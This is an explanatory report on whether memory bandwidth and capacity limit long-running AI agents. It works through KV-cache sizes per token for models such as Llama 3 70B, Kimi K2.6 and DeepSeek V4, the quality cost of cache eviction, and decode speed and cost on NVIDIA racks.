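# Will memory bandwidth and capacity limit the capability gains from long-running AI agents?

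## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it has finished a task. Companies now let agents work for hours or days at a time. Some engineers and forecasters argue that computer memory, more than computing power, will limit what such agents can do. They point out that everything an agent has read and written has to stay in fast memory, and that the chip has to go through it again for every word the agent adds. The example of a coding agent below introduces most of the terms needed to judge this argument.

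Suppose a programmer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair a failing test. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the programmer's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. Each new prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

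Models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. A model's context is all the tokens it can draw on at a given moment, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can accept, including its own output. When the context passes a set length, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working.

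For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran on Codex and on Claude Code, Anthropic's competing product. At the median, a call to the model carried about 119,000 tokens of earlier context but only 875 new ones, and the model wrote 214. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, while humans used 1.4 trillion. The agents were mostly rereading earlier context.

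### What sits in memory, and what has to move

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. While the model runs, they sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, which is usually a GPU. To produce a token, the model also has to relate it to the earlier tokens, using two sets of numbers for each of them, called keys and values. Recomputing these for 119,000 tokens at every step would waste a huge amount of computation, so the server stores them in the KV cache, which grows with the context.

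A model processes a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the input tokens in parallel and builds their KV cache. In decode, it generates output tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. When our agent comes back with the printed file, the server may still have the KV cache for everything earlier. Engineers call this a cache hit, and it means prefill covers only the new tokens. If the server has discarded the cache, prefill has to process the earlier tokens again as well. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7 percent of input tokens in their sessions came from the cache.

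Memory capacity is the number of bytes a memory can hold. *Durable Agentic AI Sessions in GPU Memory* gives figures for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, running on NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of HBM. The model's weights take up about 60 gigabytes, and each token of an agent's context adds about 0.035 megabytes. A context of 119,000 tokens would need a little over 4 gigabytes, so the remaining 20 gigabytes or so would hold four such agents.

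Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between the memory and the processor. For each new token in decode, the processor has to read the weights and the agent's whole KV cache. Servers process many requests together as a batch so that one reading of the weights serves all of them, but they still have to read each agent's KV cache separately. *TileLens* (2026) states that bandwidth sets the speed of decode, batching raises total output, and capacity limits the size of the batch.

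Whether memory bandwidth or computing power limits speed depends on operational intensity, the number of arithmetic operations the processor performs per byte moved. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations and move about 3.35 trillion bytes each second, so its break-even point is 295 operations per byte. Below that figure, the arithmetic units wait for data and the work is memory-bound; above it, the work is compute-bound. Prefill tends to be compute-bound because the processor uses each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. Decode is memory-bound. For Llama-3-70B, an older open model from Meta, running on an H100, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that the break-even point is between six and more than two hundred times decode's operational intensity, across a range of batch sizes and context lengths. The break-even point varies with the hardware, and *KernelSight-LM*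 (2026) points out that the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another. A claim about which resource is the limit therefore needs to specify the chip.

The phrase "memory wall" comes from Wulf and McKee's *Hitting the Memory Wall* (1995). They assumed that processors were speeding up by 80 percent a year and memory by 7 percent, and concluded that within a decade memory alone would set the speed of programs, though they called this prediction "probably wrong too". The gap did keep widening. Over twenty years, peak computing power grew 60,000-fold and memory bandwidth 100-fold, according to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). Agents revived the idea because their contexts are so long. *Lachesis* (2026) puts the peak context of an agent workload at 29 times that of a chatbot workload. *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a critique of the 1995 paper, argues that the paper's main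 error was assuming that a constant share of memory accesses miss the processor's small fast cache. A forecast about agents can go wrong in the same way if it assumes that each token of context will always take the same number of bytes.

### Bottlenecks, hard limits and high prices

In this report, the bottleneck is the resource that would raise output by the largest percentage if we had 1 percent more of it and everything else stayed the same. In symbols, if *Y* is output and *R* is the amount of a resource, the bottleneck is the resource with the largest d ln *Y* / d ln *R*. Suppose a decode step needs 20 milliseconds to move data between memory and the processor and 5 milliseconds for arithmetic, and the two overlap. Bandwidth is then the bottleneck, because 1 percent more of it would make decoding about 1 percent faster, while 1 percent more computing power would not make it any faster.

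Under this definition, full memory is not evidence that memory is the limit. Operators fill whatever HBM they have because empty memory earns them nothing, so memory will be full whether an extra gigabyte would help a great deal or not at all. The definition also requires specifying the output being limited, since the resource that limits the speed of a single agent may not be the one that limits how many agents a server can run. The limiting resource may also be outside the chip. *DualPath* (2026) traces idle GPUs in agent workloads to the network link that loads KV caches from storage, not to a shortage of computing power or HBM.

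Industry leaders often use the word in another sense, to mean whatever companies can't buy enough of. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said of the obstacles to building more AI infrastructure, "Right now, it's memory", and added that it had been power in the past (Bloomberg, *OpenAI's Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI*, 2026). Memory chips can be scarce on the market while computing power limits the servers already running, and memory can limit those servers even when chips are easy to buy.

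A hard limit also differs from a high price. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, drew on both in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in the company. On a given set of chips, Pope argued, no customer can get a token faster than the time it takes to read the weights out of memory, whatever they pay. That is a hard limit, though only for those chips. Yet Patel noted that some coding products sell a fast mode with 2.5 times the speed at six times the price, so their ordinary speed must be some way from the limit, and most users get it because it is cheaper. (The formulas behind this come later, with the timing of decode.)

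The difference matters a lot for forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expects a shortage of computing resources to affect agents' long contexts in particular. Its *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that the shortage will raise the price of the best models, while everyday users move to smaller ones that soon match what the best can do today. If that is right, a shortage could be severe without reducing the capabilities available to most people, though it would still determine who can afford to run a thousand agents at once.

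### Four versions of the claim

"Memory limits agents" can mean that memory limits how fast one agent generates, how much context it can use, how many agents can run at a given price, or how well developers can train agents on long tasks. Any one of these can be true without the others. Slow or expensive agents can in principle do the same work given more time or money, but limits on context and training more directly affect what an agent can do.

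If memory is the limit, a chip with more bandwidth and the same computing power should generate tokens for a single agent faster, nearly in proportion. Chipmakers are investing on a similar assumption. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) identifies the delay per token for a single agent as the measure on which GPUs with HBM do worst against chips that keep the weights in SRAM, a faster memory on the processor itself. NVIDIA paid $20 billion for a licence to one such design from Groq and now offers a Groq-based rack to handle decode alongside its own GPUs. Evidence against the speed claim would be a chip with twice the bandwidth that speeds up a single agent only slightly, because some other delay has become the limit. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes decode as inherently memory-bound, but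 it also names one possible delay of this kind, the time that small messages take to travel between chips.

Faster generation also helps less if the agent spends much of its time running tools. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, tools took about 60 percent of the time between a request and its answer, and generation took about 41 percent. Instant generation would have made those requests about 1.7 times as fast overall. Most of the requests were short (4.3 minutes on average), so the split may differ for agents that run all day.

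The claim about context would gain support if context windows grew whenever engineers shrank the KV cache or added memory, and only then. Pope reads the recent history of context lengths in roughly this way, though that argument needs separate examination. A model that accepts a million tokens comfortably but uses them poorly would count against the claim, because more memory would not fix that. The *TraceLab* sessions suggest that memory does not set a single limit on context length. At the 99th percentile, calls in Claude Code used about 918,000 tokens of cached context, while those in Codex levelled off near 231,000. Both products were on sale in the same months, so the fourfold difference looks more like a decision about cost or quality than a physical limit.

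HBM capacity should matter most for how many agents can run at a given price. *MemExplorer* (2026) reports that agent workloads raise the demand for capacity sharply and the demand for bandwidth only moderately. If capacity is the limit, a server's total output should stop rising, or fall, as agents are added and their KV caches no longer fit. Lau, Cao and colleagues (2026) saw something close to this in *AgentPerfBench* when they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 200 to 320 across many combinations of model and chip. For chat, the median combination completed 11 percent more requests per second. Of 66 combinations running agents, 41 stayed within 10 percent of their earlier rate and 15 lost more than 10 percent. Lau and colleagues attribute the losses to pressure on memory capacity, which fits their calculations, but they did not directly measure servers discarding caches.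 The models they tested were also fairly small, with contexts of at most 32,000 tokens.

A large fall in the cost of running agents while memory per chip barely changes would count against this version. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), from NVIDIA, reports such a case. Between the company's Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin generations, HBM capacity per GPU rose by roughly 3 percent, while agent throughput per dollar rose by up to 30 times on a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The vendor chose this figure, and it gives the maximum gain, not the typical one. The newer generation also has faster memory: Ma and Patterson list 2,048 gigabytes per second for a stack of the HBM type it uses, compared with 1,254 for the previous type. The comparison therefore counts against the view that capacity per chip fixes the number of agents, but much less against the view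 that bandwidth is the limit. There is also a tradeoff between price and speed, because a smaller batch serves each agent faster but shares each read of the weights among fewer agents, which raises the cost per agent.

The version about training is the hardest to observe from outside. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* explains that long tasks require many rollouts because the model needs at least one success to learn from. If an agent succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts, a hundred independent rollouts give it a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and each rollout builds up a long KV cache. The claim would gain support if a developer added memory without adding computing power and got more finished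 rollouts and better agents as a result. It would lose support if the chips mostly stood idle while rollouts waited for software tests to finish, or if extra rollouts taught the model little because nobody could reliably tell good long work from bad.

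## How much memory an agent's context takes, and how far it can be shrunk

All four versions of the claim depend on how many bytes of KV cache each token of context takes up, which anyone can calculate for a model whose design is public. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that number fell by a factor of 437 between the company's first model and its latest.

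### The formula, and two models that give very different answers

A language model is a stack of layers, and most layers contain an attention step, in which the newest token looks up the earlier ones. The layer computes a query for the new token, compares it with the key of every earlier token, and mixes together the values of the tokens whose keys match best. It does this several times in parallel, in units that engineers call heads. Each key or value is a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the head dimension. For an ordinary model, then:

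bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value that each head stores. Llama 3 70B, the older Meta model from the last section, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and it stores each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Each token therefore takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB. A context of 131,072 tokens, the maximum for the model's 3.1 update, needs 43 GB.

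*Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the memory maker Micron and Argonne National Laboratory, gives the same 328 KB per token for a model of this design. Its figure for the larger Llama 3.1 405B, 1.05 MB per token, is too high for the model it describes, which has 8 key-value heads and about 126 layers. With the usual head dimension of 128, the formula gives 516 KB, about half as much.

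Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights, fourteen times as many as Llama 3 70B. It needs far less memory per token because each layer stores one compressed vector instead of separate keys and values for every head. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that this vector has 576 numbers in other Kimi models with the same design. At one byte per number, 61 layers take 35,136 bytes, or about 35 KB, per token. Epoch AI's figure of 280 MB for 8,000 tokens also works out to 35 KB per token. A context of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 4.5 GB, and a million tokens take 35 GB.

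One of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks has 13.4 TB of HBM. K2.6's weights take 500 GB at four bits each, which leaves 12.9 TB, enough for about 2,900 sessions of 128,000 tokens or about 370 sessions of a million. Both numbers are upper limits, since a server also needs working memory and may hold more than one copy of some weights. Llama 3 70B would fit only about 310 sessions of 131,072 tokens in the same rack, even though its weights take up much less space.

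Llama uses 9.3 times as much memory per token as K2.6 because of three differences that multiply together. Llama stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer and K2.6 stores 576, a factor of 3.6. Llama also stores each number in 16 bits where K2.6 uses 8, a factor of 2, and has 80 layers where K2.6 has 61, a factor of 1.3.

### Making each factor smaller

Because the formula is a product, savings on different factors multiply. The oldest saving comes from reducing the number of key-value heads. Early models gave every query head its own keys and values. In Llama 3 70B, the 64 query heads are split into groups of eight, and each group shares one key-value head. Without that sharing, the model would need 2.6 MB per token.

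K2.6's method, latent compression, goes further. During training, the model learns to compress each token's keys and values, across all heads, into one short vector and expand it again when needed. To avoid expanding the whole cache for every new token, engineers fold the expansion into the matrices that produce the queries and outputs, so the processor works on the short vectors directly. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly quadruples the arithmetic that attention needs per token. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile in decode, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting for data.

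A model can also save memory by having fewer layers whose cache grows with the context. Linear attention replaces the list of past keys and values with a state, a fixed-size table of numbers that the layer updates with each token. Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, uses linear attention in three of every four layers. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) gives figures for Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model it covers in detail, which has 8 ordinary layers and 24 linear ones. The linear layers hold about 25 MB in total, whatever the length of the context. The ordinary layers store 16,384 numbers per token, or 33 KB at 16 bits, so their cache reaches 25 MB at 768 tokens and about 3.3 GB at 100,000. At that length, the model needs close to a quarter of the memory it would need if all 32 layers were ordinary.

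A model's size is a poor predictor of its cache size. Qwen3.5-4B has four billion weights and K2.6 has a trillion, yet their caches take almost the same number of bytes per token.

Developers keep some full-attention layers because a fixed-size state cannot preserve every detail of a long text, and attention over stored tokens is better at finding one exact item. Several developers use similar proportions. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with three memory-saving layers for every full-attention layer, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that one quarter is the most common share of full-attention layers in models released in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 69 linear layers and 24 that use latent compression.

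*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that K3 needs about 25 GB for a million tokens, assuming a 512-number vector and 16-bit storage. It estimates that a conventional stack of the same depth and width would need about 2.7 TB, 107 times as much. That baseline makes K3's saving look too large because it uses more than 2.5 MB per token, as if every head in every layer kept its own keys and values. If all 93 layers used latent compression, the cache would be only 3.9 times as large as K3's.

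Each stored number also takes fewer bytes than before. Storing a value in fewer bits means rounding it to one of a few levels, which works badly when a handful of numbers in a vector are much larger than the rest, because the levels must be spaced further apart to cover them. *TurboQuant* (2025), a method from Google Research, addresses this by rotating each vector at random before rounding it. *PolyKV* (2026) explains that the rotation spreads the vector's length evenly over its coordinates, so each one follows a known bell-shaped distribution. The software can then use one fixed set of levels for every vector, without first studying the model's data. At 3 bits there are eight levels, and the average squared error is about 3 percent of the vector's squared length. Each further bit divides the theoretical limit on the error by four. Going from 16 bits to 3 shrinks the cache slightly more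 than fivefold.

DeepSeek's recent models save memory in two more ways. The first is to merge tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that alternates between two kinds of attention layer. One merges the entries of every 4 tokens into one, and the other merges those of every 128. Each merged entry is a weighted average, and the model learns how to set the weights. Each layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens unmerged, since recent text tends to matter most. The memory these tokens take does not grow with the context.

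The other saving is to let several layers use the same cache. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, combines this with merging and four-bit storage, and DeepSeek reports that it needs 890 bytes per token. The published design is detailed enough to reproduce that number:

- Of the model's 40 layers, 4 create a long-range cache, 34 reuse one of those four, and 2 look only at the latest 128 tokens.
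- Three of the four caches merge tokens in pairs, and the fourth keeps one entry per token. The model therefore stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token.
- Each entry serves as both key and value. It has 512 four-bit numbers, plus an 8-bit scale for every 16 of them, which makes 288 bytes.
- Each entry also has a short index key for searching, with 128 four-bit numbers and their scales, which adds 68 bytes.

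The total is 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes. A million tokens of context fit in 0.9 GB.

### Why sparse attention saves more reading than storage

Both DeepSeek models also use sparse attention, in which each new token attends to only a small selection of the earlier ones. This does not shrink the cache, because different tokens select different entries and the model has to store every entry it might select. For example, an agent that has ignored a file for three hours may need a line from it in the next step. The model also needs an index to search, which can slightly increase the amount stored.

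By a rough count, some layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, read about a tenth of what they store to generate each token. These layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. Each entry takes about 576 bytes, plus 64 for its index key, so one layer stores about 160 MB. For each new token, the model scans all of the layer's index keys (16 MB) and reads in full only the 1,024 entries that score highest (0.6 MB). The scan accounts for nearly all the data read.

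Reiner Pope, the chip-startup founder quoted in the last section, told Patel that DeepSeek's sparse attention makes the amount of data read grow with the square root of the context. V4 instead reads a constant number of entries in full, while its scan still grows in direct proportion to the context but uses far fewer bytes per token. V4.1-Flash also reduces the scan. One layer in the second half of the model searches the whole context and passes a shortlist of up to 16,384 positions to the later layers, which search only those positions.

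Sparse attention mainly helps with speed, which is limited by bandwidth, and does little to increase the number of agents that fit in HBM. Merging tokens, sharing caches and storing fewer bits help with both.

### The right baseline, and the mistake of using an old one

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10 percent of the KV cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the smaller V4-Flash needs 7 percent. V3.2's cache was already small because it used latent compression. According to DeepSeek, V4's cache is about 2 percent of the size of the cache in a conventional 16-bit design with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128.

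These percentages are consistent with each other. V4-Pro has 61 layers, so the conventional design would need 250 KB per token, and 2 percent of that is 5 KB. If 5 KB is a tenth of V3.2's figure, V3.2 needs about 50 KB. V4.1-Flash has about a quarter of V4-Flash's cache, which puts V4-Flash at about 3.6 KB, or 7 percent of V3.2's 50 KB.

The table below lists the sizes given so far. The rows for V3.2 and V4 come from DeepSeek's ratios, and the row for K3 depends on the assumptions above.

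| Model | Per token | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 328 KB | 42 GB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 50 KB | 6.4 GB | 50 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 KB | 4.5 GB | 35 GB |
| Kimi K3 | about 25 KB | 3.4 GB | 25 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 KB | 0.6 GB | 5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB | 0.5 GB | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.1 GB | 0.9 GB |

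A common mistake is to take the bytes per token from the top of this table and apply them to the models at the bottom. Llama 3 70B is still a popular textbook example, partly because its design is so simple. At its rate, one agent with a million tokens of context would need 328 GB, more than the HBM of any GPU discussed here. V4.1-Flash would need 368 times less. At 100 million tokens, a length discussed later, Llama 3 70B's rate gives 33 TB and V4.1-Flash's gives 89 GB. Anyone forecasting memory needs should state which model their figure comes from and how fast they expect that figure to fall.

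Memory use can also be underestimated, because a design's theoretical size is a minimum and real servers can use much more. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) ran recorded coding sessions through DeepSeek-V4-Pro on two generations of NVIDIA GPU. The cache in HBM held about 22 million tokens on the B200 and 43 million on the newer B300. If both servers had eight GPUs, as the configuration's label suggests, the B300 server had roughly 800 GB more memory for 21 million more tokens. That is about 38 KB per extra token, compared with the 5 KB implied by DeepSeek's figures.

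The unmerged tokens may explain the gap. A running agent needs only the latest 128 in each layer, but a server must keep them for the whole context to be able to resume from any earlier point in a session. DeepSeek estimates that this full set is about eight times as large as the merged cache, which would bring the total to around 45 KB per token. Better software could recover most of that space, but until it does, an operator who plans for 5 KB per token will run out of memory much sooner than expected.

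### What smaller caches cost in quality

The methods described so far are part of a model's design, and the model learns to work with them during training. Eviction instead deletes entries from the cache of a finished model, keeping those that seem likely to matter. Judging which entries will matter is especially hard with an agent. When a person asks a question about a document, the relevant passages can be identified from the question, but an agent collects files and search results before anyone knows what it will need from them.

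*Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from compaction, which in this paper means shrinking the cache itself without writing a summary. Agents were given two kinds of search task: BrowseComp-Plus, which asks hard questions with a single correct answer, and WideSearch, which asks for a table assembled from many separate facts. After each turn, the system cut that turn's cache to 20 percent of its length. It chose what to keep by using queries meant to resemble the agent's future ones. In some runs it took these queries from the turn that had just ended. In others it waited one more turn and used the queries the agent made during that turn. The ranges in the table cover two ways of choosing queries without waiting.

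| Model and task (score out of 100) | No eviction | Evict immediately | Evict one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 32.8–45.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 33.0 | 9.0–21.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, WideSearch | 44.6 | 24.3–24.6 | 37.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, WideSearch | 31.9 | 15.7–17.2 | 25.9 |

Waiting a single turn before eviction recovers much of the loss. The damage is greatest on WideSearch, where the agent has to report many small facts and needs all of them. Delayed eviction also lengthened the runs: the median Qwen agent took 38 turns on BrowseComp-Plus, up from 20, and 39 on WideSearch, up from 24. Liu and colleagues do not establish why, but an agent that has lost a result may well search for it again, and the extra turns offset some of the savings from the smaller cache.

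Larger models lost less accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B kept most of its accuracy under delayed eviction, while its peak cache was up to 3.5 times smaller and the server's throughput rose by up to 4.2 times. The peak shrank by less than the fivefold cut because the agent's instructions and latest turns stayed at full length.

Other experiments show how eviction can fail. *TRACE* (2026) studies agents that can call many tools, each with a definition in the prompt that explains how to use it. On a standard test of tool calling, these definitions filled 79 to 92 percent of the opening part of the context. Any one turn uses only a few of them, so deleting the rest would save a lot of memory, but if the agent then calls a tool whose definition has been deleted, the call fails. *StepKV* (2026) finds that deleting individual tokens can break a chain of reasoning partway through, and that waiting until the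 agent has finished a step works much better when memory is tight. In *AgentKV* (2026), the choice of eviction method made the most difference in conversations of many turns, where old instructions and tool results still mattered, and long-running agents spend most of their time in such conversations.

Memory savings built into a model during training appear to harm performance much less, though the evidence comes from models that also differ in many other ways. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, the scores of DeepSeek's untuned base models rose from 40.2 for V3.2 to 44.7 for V4-Flash and 45.2 for V4.1-Flash, while the cache per token shrank by a factor of more than 50. After further training, V4.1-Flash solved 74.2 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test for coding agents, compared with 54.4 percent for V4-Flash. But V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many weights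 as V4-Flash and was trained on 45 trillion tokens rather than 32 trillion. Such changes could have raised the scores even if the smaller cache made the model's memory worse.

In the interview with Patel, Pope agreed that sparse attention is a big improvement, but argued that it cannot solve the memory problem by itself because a model that is too sparse loses too much quality. He gave no figure for that limit.

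Some of the evidence supports him. Developers who could make every layer linear still keep about a quarter of them as full attention. DeepSeek rejected a design in which the whole model shares one selection of tokens, saying that it limits performance. V4-Pro retrieves items from its context about equally well up to about 128,000 tokens, then gets worse. The base models of V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro score within about 1.5 points of each other on several tests of knowledge and coding, but on LongBench-V2 V4.1-Flash scores 45.2 and V4-Pro, the larger model, scores 51.5. Compression could explain that gap, since V4-Pro has five to six times as much cache per token, but V4-Pro also has three times as many weights.

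With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro still beat one leading closed model, though it trailed another. DeepSeek tested all three on one task that requires finding specific items in a long conversation and another that requires answering questions about a large set of documents. V4-Pro scored 83.5 and 62.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.3 and 53.8, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9 and 71.7. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published how its model stores context, so we can't tell from these scores how much sparsity affected the results. But they show that a model can keep 2 percent of a conventional cache and remain competitive on the kind of task where the loss should be most visible.

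Pope is probably right that there is a limit, but V4.1-Flash suggests that the models he had in mind in the spring of 2026 had not reached it. Training the same model on the same data with several cache sizes, then testing each version on long agent tasks, would settle the question. Quick tests may not be enough. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba, describes designs that looked equally good during early training and differed only in later evaluation. DeepSeek also warns that V4.1-Flash may select the wrong tokens in situations that its tests did not cover.

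### What Gemini's prices suggest about closed models

The companies behind the most capable models do not publish how many bytes of memory each token of context takes. Pope tried to estimate the figure for Gemini 3.1 from its prices, which are 50 percent higher for requests of more than 200,000 tokens. He reasoned that Google's costs depend on whichever takes longer in decode, the arithmetic or reading memory. Arithmetic time hardly changes with context length, but reading time grows with it, so beyond some length memory sets the cost. Pope assumed that this length is 200,000 tokens, because a sensible seller would raise the price near that point.

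He also assumed that the batch is large enough for the cost of reading the weights to be negligible. The remaining terms are the cache, with *s* bytes for each of *L* tokens, and the arithmetic, with one multiplication for each of the *N* weights that the model uses per token. If the hardware moves *W* bytes and performs *C* multiplications per second, the two times are equal when

*L* × *s* / *W* = *N* / *C*, so *s* = (*N* / *L*) × (*W* / *C*)

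Pope guessed that *N* is 100 billion and took *C* / *W* to be 300, which gives 100 billion / (200,000 × 300) = 1,667 bytes, or roughly 2 KB per token. He considered this plausible, if a little small, and described a design with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and a single long-range cache shared by all the layers. Keys and values together would then take 2,048 numbers per token, or 2 KB at one byte each.

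The estimate is uncertain, partly because it is proportional to the guess of 100 billion, which Pope himself called conjecture. Pope also derived the ratio of 300 by counting four-bit numbers, which are half a byte each. Counted in bytes, the ratio is about 600, and the estimate drops to roughly 830 bytes. Epoch AI's listed specifications for NVIDIA's rack give nearly the same result, with 625 multiplications per byte and an estimate of 800 bytes. If Google uses eight-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed, the estimate returns to about 1,600 bytes. Google also runs Gemini on its own chips, which may have a different ratio.

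The calculation uses the point at which the surcharge starts, but not its size. On Pope's assumptions, a token generated at 300,000 tokens of context costs Google 50 percent more than one generated at 200,000, which matches the surcharge. But at a million tokens, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts, a token costs five times as much, and Google would lose money on a 50 percent surcharge unless its ordinary price left a wide margin. Very few requests may be that long, or Gemini may use some form of sparse attention. If it does, the price reflects the bytes Gemini reads per token, and it could store considerably more.

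Even so, the method can rule out some possibilities. Suppose Gemini used 100 billion weights per token and, like K2.6, had a cache of 35 KB per token of context, and read the whole cache at every step. By Pope's formula, memory would begin to determine the cost once the context reached about 9,500 tokens, so a flat price up to 200,000 tokens would make little sense. If Google's prices follow its costs at all, Gemini reads far fewer bytes per token of context than K2.6 does. A figure near 2 KB would put it between V4.1-Flash and V4-Flash.

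## How fast an agent can generate text, and what more speed costs

During decode, the processor rereads the KV cache for every new token, so the cache takes up time as well as memory. A short formula gives that time, and therefore an upper limit on how fast an agent can generate text. The formula also helps in judging what AI companies charge for extra speed.

### The time of one decode step

In one decode step, a server produces one new token for each agent in the batch. Moving the data and doing the arithmetic can overlap, so the step takes about as long as the slower of the two:

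step time = the larger of memory time and compute time

memory time = (*W* + *B* × *L* × *s*) / bandwidth

*W* is the size of the weights in bytes, *B* the number of agents in the batch, *L* the length of each agent's context in tokens, and *s* the bytes of cache per token. Only the second term contains *B*, because the hardware reads the weights once for the whole batch but must read each agent's cache separately. Compute time is *B* times the number of operations needed per token, divided by the number of operations the hardware can perform per second.

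Epoch AI applied these formulas to Kimi K2.6 on NVIDIA's GB200 rack, whose 72 GPUs can together read 576 TB per second from memory. Reading the 500 GB of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, which limits each agent to about 1,150 tokens per second if each step yields one token. A nearly empty rack can be slightly faster because K2.6 is a mixture of experts, a model that divides most of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token (about 32 billion weights out of a trillion). Once about a hundred agents share the rack, their tokens together use nearly all the groups, so the server has to read nearly all the weights at each step.

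At 35 KB per token, reading each agent's cache then adds 0.5 microseconds for a context of 8,000 tokens, 7.8 for 128,000 and 61 for a million. The table shows the result for a batch of 256 agents.

| Context per agent | Reading weights | Reading caches | Caches' share of memory time | Tokens per second per agent, in theory | Tokens per second per agent, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.87 ms | 0.12 ms | 13% | 1,007 | 120 |
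| 128,000 | 0.87 ms | 2.0 ms | 70% | 349 | 69 |
| 1 million | 0.87 ms | 15.6 ms | 95% | 61 | 17 |

The last column uses corrections that Epoch AI fitted to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design. The best fit assumes that the GPUs achieve 30 percent of their stated bandwidth and 65 percent of their stated computing power, and that every step takes an extra 5 milliseconds regardless of batch size. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time GPUs spend sending data to each other. The largest runs used far fewer GPUs than a full rack, so the figures for the rack are extrapolations.

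They are close to the speeds that customers get. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, Codex generated a median of 61 tokens per second once its output had begun. The median context in those sessions was a little under 128,000 tokens.

Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest acceptable speed for each agent. At that speed, by the calibrated figures, the rack can serve about 790 agents with 128,000 tokens of context each, or about 100 with a million. Its memory can hold 2,900 agents at the shorter length and 370 at the longer. For a model like K2.6, bandwidth therefore limits the number of agents well before capacity does, unless customers accept slower output or many of the agents are waiting for tools.

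Arithmetic has little effect on generation speed. At a context of about 8,500 tokens, K2.6 needs roughly 0.3 microseconds per agent for arithmetic in each step and 0.5 microseconds for reading memory. Both times grow with the context, but reading time grows faster. By Epoch AI's formulas, decode on this rack can become compute-bound only when contexts are shorter than a little over 2,000 tokens, regardless of batch size.

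### How much a larger batch saves

Sharing a rack among more agents lowers the cost of each token, but long contexts remove most of that benefit. The cost of a token is the step time divided by the number of agents, multiplied by the rent of the rack. With 8,000 tokens of context each, going from 100 agents to 1,000 cuts the rack time per token nearly sevenfold, from 9.2 microseconds to 1.4. With 128,000 tokens each, the same change cuts it only from 16.5 microseconds to 8.7, and each agent runs five times slower. Adding more agents cannot bring the time per token below 7.8 microseconds at that context length, because reading one agent's cache takes that long.

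Reiner Pope, in his interview with Patel, gave a rule of thumb for how large a batch should be. He set the time to read all the weights equal to the time to do arithmetic with the ones in use, and solved for the batch:

*B* = (multiplications per second / weights read per second) × (total weights / weights used per token)

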